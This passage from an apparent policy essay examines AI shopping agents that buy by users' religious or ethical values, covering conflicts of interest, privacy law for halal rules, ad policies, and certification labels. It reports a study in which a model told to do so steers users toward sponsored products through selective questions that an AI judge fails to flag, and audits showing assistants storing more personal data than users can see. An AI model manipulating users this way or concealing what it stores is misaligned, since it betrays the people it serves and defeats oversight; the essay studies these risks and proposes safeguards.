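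There seems to be little experience with shopping agents funded this way. The nearest example is AskCR, an AI adviser from Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products. Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* describes AskCR as based on the organisation's own test data and "free from commercial influence". Laboratory tests are useful for dishwashers, but someone would still have to pay for slaughterhouse inspections.

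### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawmakers could require operators to put users first without changing how the agent earns money. Consumer Reports and Stanford University propose something close to this, which they call "loyalty by design". Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes an agent that would resist "hidden kickbacks" and might have a legal duty, like a fiduciary's, to act in the user's best interest. Software can't bear such a duty, so the proposal places it on the operator. It also calls for safeguards in the operator's bylaws, its handling of data, the agent's instructions and tools, its dealings with other agents, and payments.

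No one has yet shown how such a duty affects shopping agents, but economists have studied it in the sale of annuities, retirement products that people buy from an insurer now for income later. American insurers pay brokers commissions of zero to over 10% of the customer's investment for selling variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them.

Egan, Ge and Tang (2020), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, found that annuity sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. Brokers also earned more from annuities that were worse for investors, with commissions averaging 1.9 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of annual expenses.

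In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made brokers act in their clients' best interests when selling retirement products. A court struck it down in 2018, but firms had already begun to comply. Egan and his co-authors found that sales of the most expensive quarter of variable annuities fell by 52%, and that insurers made cheaper ones more available. They estimate that the rule raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by up to 0.3 percentage points a year.

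Some of the fall in sales may have had other causes, because the whole market was shrinking. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that total variable annuity sales fell by 19% over the same period. Some customers may also have lost access to a broker. The researchers estimate that investors still gained on average unless the returns of those who lost access fell by more than 5.7 percentage points a year.

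*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) reached a similar result with a different method. It compared American states whose courts already hold all brokers to a fiduciary duty with neighbouring states whose courts do not. It found that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or about $250 a year on a $100,000 investment, and reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. A 2020 draft of the study, which compared one large insurer's sales in counties along state borders, found no fall in the total amount customers invested.

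These are good evidence that a duty of loyalty can change what commission-paid sellers recommend, even where commissions remain legal. The effect might be smaller for declared values, because disloyalty is harder to prove. An investigator can calculate whether an annuity was too expensive, but a household that bought a chicken would have to show which halal standard it had asked for and that the chicken didn't meet it. A regulator that imposes the duty should therefore also require operators to keep a written record of the user's value rule and the evidence behind each purchase.

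Banning the payments outright may help users less than it seems. *The Market for Conflicted Advice* (Chang and Szydlowski, 2020) presents a theoretical model of advisers who have conflicts of interest and compete for customers. In the model, a ban on conflicted fees improves the information customers get but leaves them no better off overall, whereas educating the least informed customers can benefit everyone. A regulator should check whether users of commission-free agents end up with better baskets at a lower total cost.

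### Will competition keep agents honest?

The case against any regulation is that disloyal agents will lose their users. Switching is fairly easy, and companies compete over how they make money. Anthropic, for example, released videos mocking ads in ChatGPT. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that only 24% of respondents to a *Vogue Business* survey trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, so an operator that hopes to win over the rest has a lot to lose from a scandal.

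This argument works only if users find out that an agent has steered them, and they rarely do. A household might choose between a $20 subscription and a free agent whose steering adds $25 a month to the grocery bill. It sees the $20 on its bank statement, but the $25 is spread over forty items whose prices change anyway. If the steering also leads the household to buy badly certified chicken, it may never find out. General distrust of AI doesn't help people tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one.

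Competition can even make steering worse. In the table above, an operator that steers the whole basket earns $60 a month from the household, and one with a flat commission earns $18. The operator that steers can spend much of the extra $42 on free features and advertising, which users do notice.

Opponents of the fiduciary rule also argued that competition already disciplined financial advisers. If it had, the duty should have had little effect on the products they sold. Real estate brokerage had many firms and low barriers to entry, but offices that charged lower commissions were much less likely to grow into leading firms than comparable offices that charged more. Barwick and colleagues conclude that undercutting rivals on price did not seem to work in that market.

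Shops may also block loyal agents. In *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo (2026) argues that businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers against tools that help consumers, and that Amazon and others are now using them successfully against people who shop with AI agents. A household can't easily switch to an independent agent if the shop where it buys most of its groceries blocks such agents.

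Competition would work better if someone other than the user checked whether agents respect declared values. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes plans for an open rating service that would test agents' loyalty in simulated settings, and Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) sets out a legal framework for such tests. For declared values, the most useful ratings would be each agent's payment sensitivity and its value-breach rate, reported separately for halal, vegan and other commitments. A household could then leave an agent that buys badly certified chicken without having to discover those purchases itself.

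## Recording values without exposing them to advertisers

An operator has to record a household's values before its agent can shop by them, and it may still have that record after its business model changes. A company that sells only subscriptions today could add ads next year, when it already has several years of data on users' religious commitments. Builders should therefore decide early what to record, how long to keep it and which of their systems may read it.

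### An identity or a rule

The agent could record the household's remark about keeping halal as "Muslim family", or as "no pork, no alcohol, meat only from these two certifiers". The first version is worse for shopping because Muslims disagree about what they can eat, so the agent has to guess. It is also more useful to advertisers, who could use it to target ads for holidays, clothes, loans or charities. The second has little use outside grocery shopping.

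Even so, the rule reveals a lot. Suppose that 20 of an operator's 1,000 users are Muslim. All 20 avoid pork, and so do 80 others, including Jews, Seventh-day Adventists and people who dislike the taste. Anyone who reads "no pork" in a file and guesses that the user is Muslim will be right 20% of the time. If 18 of the Muslims and two other users also name a halal certifier, the same guess based on that entry will be right 90% of the time. The choice of certifiers may even reveal how strict the family is, which the label "Muslim" does not. A vegan's rule reveals less, since "no animal products" could reflect an ethical belief, a doctor's advice or a preference.

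| What the operator keeps | What a reader of the file learns | What the agent can do next time |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslim" | The user's religion | Guess the rules, for any kind of shopping |
| "No pork, no alcohol, these certifiers" | Probably the religion, and perhaps how strict the user is | Check groceries without asking again |
| The same rule, deleted after each order | Nothing from memory, though past orders may remain | Nothing until the user repeats the rule |

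### A lasting memory or a rule for each order

Deleting the rule after each order is the most private option, but users then have to restate it each time and may forget. A family that orders four times a month and forgets to mention halal one time in fifty will place about one unfiltered order a year. An always-on agent such as a Dot also can't restock the kitchen by itself unless it keeps the rule. For strict commitments, storing the rule is usually better, as long as the agent's memory contains what the user thinks it contains.

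*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information such as religion unless the user asked. Yet 7% of the entries contained data in the categories that EU law protects most strictly, mainly health, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. ChatGPT had saved 96% of all entries without an explicit request.

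All three percentages are rough. The researchers counted a request only if the message contained a term such as "remember" or "save", so they could have missed requests worded differently. An AI model labelled the sensitive entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

The entries also went beyond what people had said. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. In the same way, it could record "user is Muslim" after a request for Ramadan recipes, even if the user was cooking for a neighbour.

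Users can't correct entries they can't see. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal details unusual enough that an agent was unlikely to guess them. They worked these details into ordinary conversations, then checked what each agent had kept. ChatGPT had stored 81% of the details and Claude 31%. On average, the memory that users could inspect showed about 20% less than the agents had stored. Even after the researchers deleted all memories and chat histories and waited 48 hours, all five agents disclosed some of the details.

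The auditors also pasted in text that contained phrases such as "remember" and asked for help with it. This raised the share of details that Copilot stored from 40% to 65%. A parent who pastes in a mosque newsletter and asks for a summary might cause an assistant to store the family's religion in the same way. The audit used free accounts and did not cover Muse or Dots, whose memories may work better or worse.

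Meta says users can tell Muse to forget specific things. In September, Meta also promised a version, due by the end of 2026, that encrypts a person's data with a key only that person holds. This encryption would protect the stored rule from Meta, but not from the shops that receive the orders.

### What a basket reveals

A household that deletes its rule still has a purchase history. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) used 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 American customers to predict personal traits. Their simple models used only whether a customer had ever bought from each product category. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.91 for identifying women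 and 0.81 for Black customers. For diabetes it was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.82 among people who lived alone and didn't share an account.

The study did not test religion, but a halal household's groceries are probably easier to interpret than most, because the chicken has a certifier's mark and a year of orders contains no bacon or wine.

Personal agents may also have access to contacts, calendars and location. In one example from *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), an AI inferred a connection to the Jewish community from names in a contact list. The AI also treated a high concentration of Latter-day Saints in an area as a sign that the user might be one. The second inference is weak, but it could still end up in an advertising profile.

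There is an established market for such profiles. The Markup's *From heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests to the depression prone* (2023) describes a file from Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft, that listed 650,000 audience segments available to advertisers. Some segments were for people who had visited mosques, churches, and Hindu and Buddhist temples. The file dated from 2021 and named no individuals. Microsoft removed it after The Markup contacted the company.

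Vice's Motherboard reported in November 2020 that Muslim Pro, an app that gives prayer times, was sending users' locations to the data broker X-Mode, whose customers included US military contractors. Muslim Pro said it would stop. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced an order banning X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling or sharing sensitive location data, including visits to places of worship. The order also required the company to delete the location data it already held unless it obtained people's consent or made the data non-sensitive. The order came more than three years after the report and could not undo the earlier sales.

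### Does a halal filter count as religious data?

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A record that a user is "Muslim" clearly falls under Article 9, but it is less clear whether "no pork" does, because it is a statement about food.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "reveals" broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics body published officials' declarations of interests online. The Court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly disclose their sexual orientation, and that this was enough for Article 9 to apply. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy (C-21/23), it held that customers' orders for medicines were health data, even though the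 customer might be buying for someone else. Neither case was about food, but by the same reasoning a filter that admits only halal-certified meat is very probably religious data in the EU.

According to *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, a guide to automated decision-making from the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, inferred data may count as special category data if an organisation intends to infer something like religion, or to treat someone differently because of that inference, regardless of how confident it is. On this test, a filter that only removes pork might not count, while an advertising segment called "halal shoppers" almost certainly would. The same database record could therefore change legal status when a second team starts using it for a different purpose.

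An operator would be safest treating every halal rule as religious data. In the UK, it would then need both an ordinary legal basis and a separate Article 9 condition, as the ICO's *Special category data* explains. If the operator relies on explicit consent, it should ask only for permission to filter groceries, which does not cover using the rule for ads.

Ethical commitments can be protected too. In *Casamitjana v League Against Cruel Sports* (2020), a British employment tribunal found that ethical veganism was a philosophical belief under the Equality Act. The ruling doesn't bind other courts and concerned discrimination at work rather than data, but it gives a vegan user a reasonable argument that a record of their ethics deserves Article 9 protection. Someone who avoids meat to lower their cholesterol would instead have to argue that the record is health data.

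Article 26(3) of a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses GDPR Article 9 data, even if the user consents. But the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, which arguably excludes a private conversation with an agent. The ban also may not cover an ad matched only to the current request, since that might not involve profiling, and it doesn't apply to organic results.

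Compliance checks have been weak even where the ban clearly applies. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that YouTube's auditors relied on a list of permitted targeting options that excluded sensitive categories. Meta's auditor noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used. Neither check would reveal whether the ad system itself had inferred a user's religion from other data.

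The household in our example lives in the United States, where its protection depends on the state. California treats religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive and lets residents limit how businesses use such data. That right covers only data collected to infer characteristics about a person, so an operator could argue that a plain grocery filter is exempt. Virginia requires consent to process data revealing religious beliefs but does not list philosophical ones, so an ethical vegan has less protection there than a Muslim. Maryland bans the sale of data revealing religious beliefs. It also lets businesses process sensitive data only where strictly necessary for a service the person requested, which matters more here because an operator that targets ads in-house may never sell the data.

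### What OpenAI and Meta allow

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, bars ads that "meaningfully" reference religion, which it groups with abortion and immigration as a sensitive social issue. It also keeps ads out of conversations focused on contentious identity issues. Its examples of sensitive personal situations include illness, grief and serious financial hardship, but not ordinary religious shopping. OpenAI says the examples are not exhaustive, so its systems might still keep ads out of a conversation in which a user asks for halal chicken.

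When personalisation is on, OpenAI may use memories and past chats to choose ads. Its help page names health, mental health and politics as sensitive topics, but not religion. The published rules suggest that a Free user with "keeps halal" in memory could ask for a barbecue menu and see an ad chosen partly because of that entry. OpenAI does not say whether this happens or whether it filters out such memories. Personalised ads were not available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first.

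Switching personalisation off does not stop OpenAI from matching ads to the current chat. Similarly, *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) reports that searches on religion, health and sexuality returned a matching ad as the first result even with Apple's personalised ads turned off.

The ban on ads that reference religion could also backfire. Read strictly, it would stop a butcher from advertising "halal-certified chicken" to a family that eats halal, but would allow an ad for ordinary chicken to be shown to them. OpenAI does not explain how it treats such product descriptions.

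OpenAI is stricter with advertisers than it appears to be with its own systems. Its *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) prohibit advertisers from uploading data on religious or philosophical beliefs, or using its audience tools to infer sensitive information about anyone. The *Ad Tools DPA*, OpenAI's data-processing contract, also prohibits them from hiding such information in the name of an audience or a tracking event. OpenAI also says that advertisers never see users' chats or memories.

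Advertisers may still learn something about a user's values from a click. According to OpenAI, they can write "context hints" describing the conversations in which an ad would be relevant, and can add their own tracking tags to the ad's link. A grocer could give a unique tag to a group of ads with the hint "halal cooking". Visitors who arrived with that tag would probably have been discussing halal food, although OpenAI does not match hints exactly. This too is an inference, and drawing conclusions about an individual from the tag might breach OpenAI's terms. But the grocer would already have the tag, and OpenAI would have trouble seeing how the grocer used it.

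Shops also send information back to the operator. OpenAI's *Conversion measurement* explains that the company adds a reference code to an ad's link so that it can connect a later purchase to the ad. The data that shops send back can include email addresses and purchases, according to OpenAI's *Conversion Terms*. An operator could keep a halal rule out of its ad system and still receive the same information in a sales report.

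Meta's assistant, Meta AI, has different rules from Muse. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose ads on its platforms, except conversations about religious views or philosophical beliefs. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that users could opt out only by avoiding the assistant. The EU, the UK and South Korea were exempt at launch, according to MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025).

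Meta's exclusion of religious views is clearer than anything OpenAI has published about religion and memory, but someone still has to decide which chats it covers. Meta says that a chat about hiking may lead to ads for hiking boots. It does not say whether a chat about halal recipes could count as an interest in food or as religious views.

For Muse, Meta makes the broader promise that it does not share conversations or stored data with its ad systems. This avoids the problem of sorting topics. The promise is narrower than one not to use the data at all, because Meta can use the queries people send to its models unless they opt out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It also does not clearly cover what a shop reports to Meta after Muse buys something there.

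### Questions that favour a sponsor

These rules govern ads and data, but an operator could also favour a sponsor through the questions its agent asks. Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, using simulated users and invented products. In each case, a language model asked the user to choose between two product features, and the user answered honestly. A separate recommender then picked a product. It received the products and the user's answer, but no information about which product had a sponsor.

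One of Li's examples involves two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. Pair A is slightly cheaper and better on one feature, while pair B is much more comfortable. If B is the sponsored pair, the agent can ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" One user cares mostly about the feature on which A is better, a little about comfort and hardly at all about batteries. This user truthfully answers "comfort", and the recommender picks B, even though B is worth 0.53 to this user on Li's scale and A is worth 0.76. Another user cares mostly about comfort and gives the same answer, and for this user B is the better choice. The two transcripts are identical, so an outsider can't tell which user the question misled.

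Li ran 40 such cases with three versions of the instructions. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. This rate didn't change when Li told the questioning model that the platform would benefit from the sale but to stay helpful. When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. That version left 12 of the 40 simulated users worse off and none better off. The effect was almost the same with a simple statistical recommender, so it came from the questions, not a quirk of the language model.

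Only an explicit order to mislead had any effect, so the experiment shows what an operator could do but doesn't establish whether any operators are doing it. All the products came from one template with two options and three features, and Li made up the users' preferences. Real shoppers might notice the omission or volunteer what they care about.

A dishonest operator can use a declared value to choose questions that steer the user toward a sponsor's product. Suppose the sponsor's chicken is free-range and carries a lenient halal certificate. The agent could ask the household whether it cares more about free-range birds or fast delivery, and never ask which certifiers it accepts. An auditor who checked only whether the recommendation fitted the answer would find nothing wrong. In Li's test, an AI judge rated all 20 of the misleading cases it examined as consistent with the user's answer.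 It caught the problem only when it separately rated whether the question had covered the real trade-off.

Li also tried a safeguard that accepted a recommendation only if it could not be much worse than the alternatives for any user who gave that answer. Otherwise the agent asked a second, neutral question. The safeguard removed nearly all the harm, but 60% of the misleading cases needed the extra question, and the results were no better than when the agent asked a neutral question first.

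Questions can also serve advertisers by drawing out information for later use. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Fortune that chatbots might start nudging people to disclose things that make them easier to target. No one had measured this, but her worry is a good reason to limit an agent to questions needed for the current order.

### A storage design that separates values from ads

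An operator can avoid most of these leaks by splitting the agent into parts and controlling what each part receives.

1. The part that asks questions runs before the agent loads any products or payment data. For halal meat it asks about certifiers and stunning every time, whoever is selling, and it logs each question with the answer.
2. A values file stores the resulting rule, the kind of shopping it applies to and the date. It contains no religion or other identity, and the agent has no second copy that the user can't see.
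3. A filter reads the file and removes products that break the rule. The ranking system receives only the products that remain.
4. The ad system receives a broad category, such as "groceries", and a region. It never receives the conversation, the rule or the filtered list, because a list of ten halal chickens would give the rule away.
5. The ad system returns a batch of, say, twenty ads. The filter discards any that break the rule, and the agent shows the first one left.
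6. The agent removes tracking tags and click codes from links, and the ad system gets only daily totals for large groups of users. Reports on individuals would let it notice that one household never sees the ads for bacon.
7. Order histories stay with the values file, and the operator deletes them once the household no longer needs them for returns or reordering. Sales data from shops can go to billing but never to an advertising profile.

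With this arrangement, a halal butcher can still reach the household if its ad is in the batch, but it cannot pay to reach only households that keep halal. The operator therefore loses the income from selling that targeting. In the earlier invented example, knowing that a shopper kept halal raised the most a chicken producer would pay for a recommendation by $0.42. The operator could lose that much on each recommendation, so it may not adopt the design unless a regulator or its customers insist.

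The shop that fills the order will still see a basket of halal chicken and a delivery address. If the shop has joined the agent's network, the operator's contract can forbid it to sell that information or use it for profiling. A shop that the agent reaches through the open web hasn't signed such a contract, so the agent should send it only what the delivery requires and leave the household's other rules out of the order notes.

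## Choosing which labels satisfy a value

The filter in the storage design depends on the quality of the rule it applies. A rule such as "meat only from these two certifiers" specifies which labels count, but few households will name certifiers unprompted. Most will say "halal", and someone then has to decide which labels satisfy the word. That decision can matter more to sellers than the ranking that follows.

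### One word, several standards

Muslims broadly agree that pork is forbidden and that an animal must be alive when the slaughterer cuts its throat. They disagree about stunning, which makes the animal unconscious before the cut. Opponents object partly because they worry that some animals die from the stun itself. Those who accept stunning usually require that the animal could recover from it. In Britain, the Halal Food Authority has long accepted such stunning, while the rival Halal Monitoring Committee has rejected it.

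Manufacturers make gelatin from the skin and bones of pigs, cattle or fish. Most halal certifiers reject pig gelatin, and some accept cattle gelatin only if the cattle were slaughtered under halal rules. A minority of scholars argue that processing turns the raw material into a new substance, so its origin no longer matters.

Certifiers may differ on how much alcohol from flavourings they allow in a food. American rules require vanilla extract to contain at least 35% alcohol. A 5 ml teaspoon of extract at that strength adds 1.75 ml of alcohol to a litre of ice-cream mix, or about 0.18% of the total. A certifier with a 0.5% limit would accept the ice cream, but one with a 0.1% limit, or one that allows no added alcohol, would reject it.

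Even if a household can answer each of these three questions in only two ways, "halal" has eight possible meanings. The United States has no official national halal standard, so certifiers write their own, and two packages labeled "halal" can meet different standards. Other values have the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, vegans disagree about honey and about sugar filtered through bone char.

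### What the default list is worth

Suppose two certifiers approved the ten halal chickens in the earlier invented example. Certifier A allows stunning and approved six of them, while certifier B forbids stunning and approved the other four. If an agent accepts both certifiers, each chicken has a 10% chance of winning the order, and a recommendation is worth up to $0.50 to its producer. If the agent accepts only B, each of the four remaining chickens has a 25% chance, and a recommendation is worth $1.25. The other six producers get nothing, however cheap or popular their chicken is.

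If 100,000 halal households each buy one chicken a week, dropping A from the list would move about 3.1 million sales a year, and $15.6 million in profit, from six producers to four. A would therefore have a reason to pay the operator to stay on the list, and B's producers would have a reason to pay to have A removed in the name of rigour. Removing A would harm households that are happy with stunned meat, because they would lose more than half their choices and probably pay more.

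An auditor who varies one producer's payment will miss this, as with the turkey bacon, because the list favours every producer with the right label. The auditor should also vary what each certifier pays and see whether the list changes.

### Why sellers look for lenient certifiers

Sellers can benefit from a loose list of accepted labels without bribing anyone, by choosing a certifier that asks less of them. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice. In the model, the owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, which examines it and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the owner's interests relative to the quality that users get. The owner wants the most sympathetic certifier that users will still believe.

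In a simplified example with invented numbers, every product has a quality score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and buyers want an expected score of at least 60. Without a label, they expect 50 and refuse to buy. A certifier that passes only products above 60 would persuade them, but so would one that passes everything above 20, because the average score between 20 and 100 is 60. The seller prefers the second certifier, which approves 80% of products instead of 40%. Half of the products it approves score below 60, so buyers would have refused them if they had known the scores.

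This version assumes that buyers know how strict each certifier is, that certifiers apply their own standards honestly, and that a seller picks its certifier before it knows its score. It also assumes that buyers care only about the average, which poorly describes a household with a strict rule, since an excellent chicken can't make up for a forbidden one. If buyers insist on an expected score of 95, the most lenient certifier they will accept passes only products that score above 90. So strict labels can survive if enough buyers are demanding and can tell the labels apart.

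An agent can help or hurt here, because it takes over telling reliable labels from unreliable ones. If it treats every halal mark as equal, a seller can use any certifier on the agent's list, even one that isn't believable. In the example, sellers would move to a certifier that passes everything, and the household would learn nothing from the label.

Suppose that 30% of halal orders come from households that reject stunned meat, and that the stricter process costs a producer $0.50 a bird. With B's label, the producer earns $4.50 a sale and can compete for every halal order. With A's label, it earns $5 a sale but can compete for only 70 of every 100 orders. If it wins the same share of the orders it competes for under either label, B's label is more profitable, because 100 × $4.50 is more than 70 × $5. This holds whenever strict households place more than 10% of orders. But if the agent ignores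 the difference between A and B, the producer can compete for every halal order with A's label and save the $0.50 a bird.

Strict labels also do better when sellers have few alternatives. Lerner and Tirole find that when the choice of certifiers is limited, the sponsor has to make more concessions to users than it would like. An agent can have a similar effect by leaving the loosest certifiers off its list. But in their model, regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive to users, and partially regulating attractive standards makes society worse off. Those results are less reassuring when buyers can't judge the certifiers, as is the case for most halal shoppers.

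### A fair trade label that did little for farmers

Even a certifier that enforces its rules can fail to deliver what shoppers want from a label. Fair trade coffee is the best-documented case. According to *The Economics of Fair Trade* (2022), the central rule of fair trade is that buyers pay certified producers at least a minimum price, which is meant to cover the average costs of sustainable production. The shoppers in the supermarket coffee experiment were presumably paying extra to help farmers, so it matters how much of that money reached them.

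de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, used the records of a large Central American association of coffee cooperatives. The data cover 11,602 deliveries from cooperatives and 3,764 sales to international buyers between 1997 and 2009. Better coffee sells for more with or without a label, so a simple comparison of prices could mislead. The researchers got around this with deliveries that the association had split, selling part as fair trade and part as ordinary coffee in the same month. They also ran the comparison on all deliveries and all sales, and the results were similar.

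When world coffee prices collapsed in the early 2000s, coffee with the fair trade label sold for roughly double the market price, about 60 cents a pound more. But the association could sell only a small part of its certified coffee at that price. The share was 13% at the worst point of the crisis and never rose above 28%.

De Janvry and his co-authors blame free entry. Any cooperative of small farmers that meets the standard can join, nobody limits the total amount of certified coffee, and certifiers earn a fee for each certification. Since 2004, producers have paid for certification themselves. More of them join as long as they expect to gain, so in the long run:

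*share sold as fair trade × premium = cost of certification per pound*

Both sides of the formula are averages over good and bad years. The researchers put the cost at 3 cents a pound, so with a premium of 10 cents, the formula predicts that producers will sell 30% of their certified coffee as fair trade. For periods when the minimum price made no difference, the researchers estimated that the share was 31.6%.

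The premium averaged 4.4 cents a pound over all certified coffee, including coffee sold as ordinary. After certification costs, producers gained 2.5 cents a pound over the whole period but lost 1.2 cents a pound in its last five years. For the median coffee-growing household in Guatemala, a gain of 2.5 cents a pound comes to about $53 a year. If farmers received the same share of that gain as of other coffee revenue, they got about $20 a year.

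The study covers one association, with data only up to 2009, and fair trade has since raised its minimum price and premium. The estimate also leaves out any benefits that don't come through the price, and the cost of certification is less certain than the premium. But the association's average share, 22%, was close to the 26% average of the few independent estimates for the whole market.

A user who asks an agent for "fair trade" coffee may want a product that meets a certification standard, or may want farmers to earn more. Certified coffee meets the first aim, but the second might be better served by coffee from a roaster that publishes what it pays growers, or by ordinary coffee and a donation. The agent should ask which the user means. It also shouldn't assume that all fair trade labels are interchangeable, because Fair Trade USA left the international system at the end of 2011 and some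 retailers have their own versions.

### Badges that agents trust

Shops, as well as certifiers, label products, and AI agents appear to give shops' badges a lot of weight. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* using ACES, a mock online shop for AI agents. The agent saw eight products in a grid and had to buy one. The researchers randomised each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and tags so they could isolate the effect of each on the agent's choices. Each model made nearly 4,000 choices.

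The table shows what happened to a product that the agent would otherwise have picked 10% of the time. The last column gives the price rise that would cancel the benefit of an "Overall Pick" badge, which reads like the shop's own recommendation.

| Model | With a "Sponsored" tag | With an "Overall Pick" badge | Price rise that cancels the badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 92% |
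| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 138% |

Both effects also appeared when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, which matters because many agents now buy from product feeds.

These are 2025 models, and Allouah and colleagues found that a model update can drastically change which products the models choose. The products were ordinary goods, such as toothpaste and office lamps, and the shoppers had no religious or ethical commitments. The penalty for a "Sponsored" tag also applies only to a product that stays in the same position. Sellers usually buy an ad to get a better position, and a move up the page can easily outweigh the penalty.

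Still, the results suggest that sellers will want to buy things that agents don't recognise as advertising. In the invented chicken example, a 10% chance of being chosen makes each appearance worth $0.50. With GPT-4.1, a "Sponsored" tag alone would cut that to $0.40, while the badge would raise it to about $1.00. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge would raise it to $2.13. A producer should therefore pay for an ad only if the ad also improves its position, but it could pay up to about $0.50 per appearance for the badge with GPT-4.1 and $1.63 with Gemini. No one seems to have measured whether sellers have started moving their budgets this way.

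A paid "values verified" badge would be an obvious product for a shop to sell. It could raise a chicken's chance of selection and let the producer charge more. Unlike "Overall Pick", it could also get a product through the filter. If the agent accepts the badge without checking the certificate, the household never learns whether the certifier allows stunning. The payment would go to the shop, so the agent's operator might not know about it.

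Fair trade suggests that the shop's fees would eventually absorb the extra profit from its badge. Suppose the badge costs $10,000 a year, any producer that passes a simple check can buy it, and all the badges together bring their holders $1 million a year in extra profit before fees. Producers keep joining until about a hundred have paid, and the shop then collects the whole $1 million. The producers are no better off, but none can afford to drop the badge while agents reward it.

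It is unclear how much a values badge would influence an agent with a clear rule. In ACES, the "Overall Pick" badge had less effect on models told to prioritise price, so telling an agent to check for a named certifier might similarly weaken the effect of a values badge. The instruction might also strengthen that effect if the agent mistakes "verified" for the certification it was told to find. The safest design removes shop badges from the listing before the agent sees it and passes on only the certifier's name and certificate number.

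Sellers can also rewrite a product's description, which is cheaper than a badge. When a second AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent, the product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, though three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect. The second model had instructions not to invent features. A real seller could write "halal-friendly" and let the agent infer that the product is halal, so the filter should treat words in a description as claims, never as labels.

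### What EU law requires of a label

The European Union has regulated some of these labels since 27 September 2026 under *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024). The directive covers sustainability labels, which are voluntary marks that promote a product or business by its environmental or social characteristics. The law firm Cooley's guide, *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026), gives Fairtrade and the Forest Stewardship Council as examples. A trader may display such a label only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The directive bans other labels outright, so an enforcement agency doesn't have to show that they misled anyone.

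Under the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which is guidance and doesn't bind the courts, a scheme must publish its requirements, develop them with experts and stakeholders, and be open on fair terms to every trader willing and able to comply. A competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader, must monitor compliance. A company may own a scheme and use the scheme's label on its own products, but the monitor must be a separate legal entity.

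A shop that sold a "values verified" badge for animal welfare or forest protection in the EU would have to meet all of these requirements. It could still charge for the badge, since none of them bars fees, and it could set a low standard, since each scheme sets its own criteria. The law makes it harder to sell a label with no checks behind it, but sellers can still choose the genuine label that is easiest to get.

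Halal and kosher marks are probably outside these rules. The directive's examples of social characteristics include working conditions, human rights, equal treatment and ethical commitments such as animal welfare, but not religious observance. However, the directive gives the term a broad meaning. The Commission says that whether the rules cover a vegan label depends on the context and on how the average consumer perceives the label. By the same reasoning, a mark that says only "halal" is likely to fall outside the rules, but one that says "halal, humane and ethical" may be covered. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

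Sellers of halal food still have to follow older EU rules against misleading consumers. These prohibit a trader from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved its product. This ban would cover a forged certificate, but not a real one from a certifier with hardly any standards.

According to the European Commission, the directive also requires a trader whose service compares products by environmental or social characteristics to explain its method in terms an average consumer can follow, identify the products and suppliers it compared, and say how it keeps the information up to date. This rule seems to cover an operator whose agent ranks chicken by its link to deforestation, and the operator's list of accepted labels is part of the method. The rule probably would not cover a purely religious filter.

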